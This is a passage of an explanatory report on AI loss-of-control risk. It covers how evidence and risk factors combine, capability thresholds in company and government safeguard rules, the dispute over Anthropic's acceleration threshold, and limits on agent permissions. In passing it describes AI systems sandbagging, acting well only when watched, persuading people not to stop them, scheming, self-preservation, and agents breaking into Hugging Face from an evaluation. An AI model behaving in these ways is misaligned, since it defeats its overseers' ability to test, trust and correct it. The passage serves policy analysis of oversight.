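Goal misgeneralisation means that a model learns a goal that works in training but differs from the one its developers intended. Two of the three studies on agency are METR's measurements of tasks that models complete on their own. Uuk and colleagues rated one weakly plausible, and they rated the other speculative because they doubted that it measured agency. They add that completing programming tasks doesn't show that a model could do dangerous work outside programming.

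The review rates loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is again a rating of the evidence, not the probability. No study did well on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since a realistic test could itself do harm. The review leaves out passive loss of control, and its "speculative" verdict on replication rests on studies older than Palisade's copying experiments.

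Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight verdicts into an estimate because "no validated model specifies how they combine". They also suspect that some properties depend on others. For example, a model may need situational awareness before it can underperform on purpose, in which case adding or multiplying separate scores for the two would misdescribe how they are related.

Even so, their summary resembles a rule of combination, since they rate six of the eight properties weakly plausible and give loss of control as a whole the same rating. They introduce the properties as ones that the literature considers necessary for loss of control. If all eight were necessary, the least plausible would set the limit, and loss of control would be weakly implausible, as they rate situational awareness. The summary is easier to defend if at least one property is dispensable. For example, a program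 that spreads faster than people can remove it doesn't need situational awareness.

### Which rule the evidence supports

The evidence supports one part of a combination rule quite well, which is that opportunity works as a multiplier. Active loss of control can't start without a harmful action within reach. A plain average that included opportunity would wrongly assign risk to a highly capable model in a sealed environment with nothing to act on. But it is hard to know that an environment is sealed. OpenAI, for example, believed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were isolated.

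Multiplying motive, capability and evasion is a reasonable guess that has passed one favourable test, but Huang and colleagues list the interactions between the three factors as an open question. There is no evidence for any rule for combining the separate capabilities, including horizon length, breadth and skill against opponents. The weakest skill might set the limit unless people, tools or other AI systems can supply what is missing, and that varies with where the system is running.

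A developer could study capabilities with the design that Ying and colleagues used for circumstances. The developer could train copies of one model to be better at persuasion, at hacking or at both, and run all the copies through the same scenarios. If the copy with both skills improved by more than the sum of the two separate gains, an average would be wrong. If neither skill helped without the other, the minimum would look right.

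Some of the evidence may already exist. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, a small model with weak hacking skill and autonomy, and MiniMax M2.5 have similar overall scores but very different strengths. If multiplying the dimensions is the right rule for these two models, they should fail about equally often.

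## One threshold or a profile as the trigger for safeguards

A trigger is a measured level at which a developer or a law requires added safeguards, such as closer monitoring of agents, stronger protection against theft of model weights, or a delayed release. Developers and legislators set the level in advance because people with a finished model to sell have a strong incentive to judge it safe enough.

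A trigger can fail in two ways. It can act too late, when a dangerous system is already in use, or it can act without need and hold back a harmless one. Suppose acting too late costs L, a needless safeguard costs N, and the chance that the system is dangerous is p. Adding the safeguard is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)N

which means p > N/(N + L). If lateness costs 19 times as much as a needless safeguard, a 5% chance of danger is enough. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a security priority.

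Safeguards also take time to build, so a trigger has to act before the danger arrives. Take the one-month horizon (167 hours) that METR has suggested catastrophic harm may require, and suppose the safeguards take six months to build. If horizons double every d months, the trigger has to be set at

167 / 2^(6/d)

hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 53 hours, somewhat above the working week that the strongest models can now manage on METR's tasks. If progress became twice as fast, it would be about 17 hours, and those models would already have passed it. A fixed trigger can therefore become too late although nobody has changed it.

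### A horizon rule applied to two systems

Suppose a law required safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon of at least 40 hours on METR's tasks. Of the two systems from the discussion of breadth, it would cover A but not B. A, the coding system with a month-long horizon, can't tell a test from real use and runs in a sealed environment with no access to the code that trains other models. B, the broad system with a one-day horizon in five fields, can tell when people are reviewing its work.

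The law would require safeguards for the coding system, which probably wouldn't need them, and none for the broad one. The broad system could behave well in tests, misbehave when nobody was watching, and persuade someone who tried to stop it to let it continue.

Lowering the limit to eight hours would cover the broad system, but it would also cover every model that matched Claude Opus 4.6's coding horizon of about 12 hours, whatever else the model could do. A more precise rule would keep the current limit and also apply safeguards to any system that reached eight hours in at least three fields and could tell when people were checking its work.

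The law's treatment of the coding system would be right if the developer let the system change training code. A task horizon is a property of the model, but the same model can need safeguards in one deployment and not in another.

### What companies and legislators measure

None of the six rules in the table below uses a task horizon as its trigger. Anthropic came close in its October 2024 policy, which included an early checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

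Companies revise these documents often, so the table lists the version of each one it describes. OpenAI, for example, announced a revision after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Rule | What decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Separate levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release. At "Critical", safeguards during development too |
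| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | For AI research, a model that could replace the research staff, or a doubled pace of progress | Plans for security, monitoring and alignment testing |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Separate levels for several kinds of misuse, for AI research, and for situational awareness combined with stealth | Safeguards for the level reached, such as automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning |
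| xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | For loss of control, the rate of dishonest answers on one benchmark | Release only if the rate is below one half |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Risk tiers that each developer defines, with loss of control as one of four required risks | The developer must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release |
| California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) | Thresholds that each large developer chooses and publishes | A public safety framework, incident reports to the state, and fines |

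The two public rules first use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which developers they cover. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations, and California's law starts at 10^26. A regulator can estimate this number before training ends. Osogami cites a rule of thumb that training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. By this rule, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold and below California's.

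Osogami considers training compute a good predictor for older language models, but not for agents that do much of their reasoning while they work. He also rejects a limit on the compute an agent uses while running, because several people can run the same agent in parallel, an agent can store one run's results and use them in the next, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

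Apart from compute, both public rules let companies choose the measures. The EU Code lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities to consider, along with evading oversight, self-replication and recognising tests. Google DeepMind's level for situational awareness and stealth comes closest to covering the dimensions that task-horizon length doesn't measure.

The xAI rule is appealing because it uses a single number that anyone can check. Its benchmark, MASK, tests whether a model under pressure asserts things it doesn't believe. But a model could lie in 40% of these tests and still qualify for release, and a model that recognised the benchmark could be honest only during the test. The score also doesn't measure a dishonest model's capabilities.

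OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure several things, but each threshold triggers safeguards on its own. A model slightly below every threshold would trigger none, even if its abilities were dangerous in combination. The broad system in the example might be one. Using a full profile would require judging the scores together, and the evidence on how the dimensions combine shows that nobody has a tested rule for doing that.

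A definition can also be too broad to serve as a trigger. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025, treats a system acting contrary to human instruction as a form of loss of control. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers in French when asked for German.

### Anthropic's threshold of two

The best-documented dispute over a single number concerns the second path in Anthropic's policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this path requires Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of model progress, at the baseline pace, in one year. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily meet the threshold, since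 researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, while still calling a factor above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

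In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

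METR also made its own estimate, the roughly twofold speed-up mentioned earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

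If 1.9 is the middle of METR's uncertainty, that interval gives the true factor roughly a two-in-five chance of being above 2. Anthropic would not have crossed a threshold based on the best estimate, but it would have crossed one based on whether a doubling can be ruled out, possibly well before. If a threshold doesn't specify how certain the measurement must be, the developer can choose how to apply it when the choice matters most, with the estimate close to the threshold.

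Other defensible methods give different numbers. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the rise to the unusually large training run behind Claude Mythos, which would bring a one-off jump.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | below 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
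| Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate from the index, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Ord's reading of Anthropic's scores | 1.4 |

According to Infobae, METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider with only the public models would therefore have measured a slower pace. METR got a lower result when it compared Anthropic's models with everyone's, possibly because Anthropic was catching up after a slow period or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

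The measured acceleration depends on the baseline as much as on the current pace. METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models, so a change in the kind of model can also speed up the index. Anthropic therefore has good reason to ask whether AI caused the acceleration, but that is harder to answer than whether the trend sped up.

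### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic removed the non-public information it wanted to withhold before METR could publish its conclusions. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models and much of the reasoning behind METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

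Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that a full account of the causes would also show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This argument has some force, and it would apply to any trigger based on how a company does its research. Task horizons avoid the problem because METR can measure a released model without learning how its developer built it.

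The redactions also distort the public debate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the index was only the part of METR's evidence that readers could see, not the main reason for its conclusion. Critics could therefore attack the index, and METR could not answer with the rest. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose comment Zvi quotes, concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the line.

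### After the threshold

On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

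A trigger that can be based on expected progress can act earlier, since benchmark scores reflect only finished research. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast, and the company did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. If the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, nearly four months passed before the announcement, equivalent to almost eight months of ordinary progress at twice the baseline pace.

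Meeting the threshold did not by itself stop anything. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications. Its policy sets out plans to record critical development activity, use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, strengthen security, and test models' alignment systematically. It also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the policy as a plan that the company can change at any time. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by the critic Nathan Calvin, who objects that version 3 abandoned the earlier commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

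On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced measures that go further. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

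A waiting period needs hardly any measurement, because it applies to every new model that advances the frontier. Its effect depends on how quickly models follow one another. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly a month or two apart. A 14-day wait would take up a quarter to half of that gap. A 90-day wait would slow the cycle much more, because it is longer than the gap and a successor could be ready before researchers could use the previous model.

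Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure. Only Anthropic knew the original training date, and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is sufficient. The waiting period also exempts alignment, security and safety research, and the company decides what counts as such research. The blog adds that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The same objection would apply to a profile-based trigger if the developer measured the profile itself.

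### Limits on what agents may do

Some proposals would restrict agents without waiting for a capability score. Osogami, for example, would regulate how long an agent may act on its own. He assumes that developers can recognise and exclude individual harmful actions, and that a few actions in a row are not much riskier than one. Nobody can be sure that the same holds for thousands or millions of actions. In its simplest form, his rule allows an agent to take T actions without human involvement only after experience has shown that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

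The rule treats the coding system and the broad system alike, since it would limit both to lengths that had proved safe. It is also more practical than safety methods that depend on knowing the state of the world in which an agent acts, because it relies on the agent's own actions, which are easy to record.

This evidence would take a lot of testing to gather, though. If n sequences of a given length pass without harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one sequence in a million is harmful, a developer would need about three million harmless ones, and then more for the next length. Osogami would also accept a sequence that is similar enough to known safe ones, which reduces the testing needed but requires a judgment about what counts as similar.

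He acknowledges that an agent might behave well until a date it has chosen, so a clean record proves little. Counting also raises difficulties, because a single command can do a great deal, a thousand agents can each stay within the limit while working together, and a person who clicks "continue" without reading resets the count.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose limits on three things outside the model. The deployment context is where people use the model, for example in a power grid or a bookshop. Affordances are the tools and resources it can use, such as internet access or a bank account. Permissions are what people authorise it to do with them. Stix and colleagues argue mainly that developers and their customers can set these limits today, without waiting for reliable measurements of capability or motive.

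Under permission limits, a request for new access triggers a review, whatever the model's task horizon. A hospital would need one, for example, if it wanted its AI system to order drugs as well as list what is running low. A system that can send payments needs more safeguards than a coding system in a sealed environment, which needs few. Permission limits also suit passive loss of control, because someone must decide each time whether to hand over another decision.

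The limits fail when people are wrong about what an agent can reach, as OpenAI was before the attack on Hugging Face. They also hinder work the most where agents are most useful. An agent that may only read a company's files can't repair its software, so there will be constant pressure to grant one more permission.

### Warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs that an attack is coming. Their seven indicators, patterns that would suggest loss of control, are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. In February 2026 they reported documented cases of all seven, which they call indications, from experiments, other research or real use.

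One scheme sorts the evidence into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures don't work.

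These levels describe what AI systems have done, so they cover propensity, which a task horizon does not measure. They are also open to interpretation. The break-in at Hugging Face began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but it harmed a real company, which is one of the marks of level 4. An official could cite the definitions either to play down the incident or to raise the alarm.

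The higher levels also require real incidents, so a government that waited for level 3 or 4 would accept some harm before acting. That makes the indicators a poor trigger for safeguards that take months to build, but they are more useful as a check on other triggers. If a model scores below every capability threshold but its agents still deceive their operators in ordinary use, the thresholds are probably in the wrong place.

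### The case for one number and the case for several

A single number is easy to compare, and it limits what a company can claim. METR could show that Anthropic's public report understated its acceleration because it could compare a figure, 1.97, with a threshold of 2. If the threshold had been a general impression of rapid progress, METR and Anthropic could each have kept their own view.

The reverse happened with Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a broader argument. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the argument rested on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. A profile of several dimensions would leave similar room for lenient readings, especially if the developer decides how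 much a low score on one dimension should offset a high score on another.

The main drawback of a single threshold is that it encourages developers to game it. If a horizon of 40 hours triggers expensive safeguards, a developer has a reason to stop at 39, test the model with weaker tools, or avoid looking too hard for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Task horizons are partly protected from this because companies like to advertise long ones and would have trouble giving customers and regulators different figures. Measures that companies don't advertise, such as skill at evading monitors, lack this protection.

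A profile is harder to game than a single threshold but takes longer to measure. METR can measure a horizon in a week or two, while its assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 1.6-fold in eleven weeks. Using more tests also creates more chances for error. Suppose there are six tests with independent errors. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and any one alarm triggers safeguards, a harmless model has a 26% chance of triggering them. If all six must agree and each detects a dangerous model 90% of the time, only 53% of dangerous models are caught.

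A sensible rule could use a short horizon, perhaps eight hours, to trigger a fuller examination and provisional safeguards. To relax those safeguards, the developer would have to show that the full profile justified it. Both of the invented systems would then be examined. The coding system would probably face few restrictions afterwards while it stayed in its sealed environment, and the broad one would keep its safeguards. Delay in finishing the profile would hurt the developer more than the public, so the developer would have much less to gain from a slow or vague assessment. Systems with horizons under eight hours would not be examined, so permission limits would still have to cover a chatbot that advises a bank or a small model trained to deceive.

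A rule based on a profile would depend on who judges the profile. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the law Amodei proposes, under which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, evaluators would have access much like employees', and regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. Power over internal use matters for loss of control because a rogue deployment could start inside the company months before any release.
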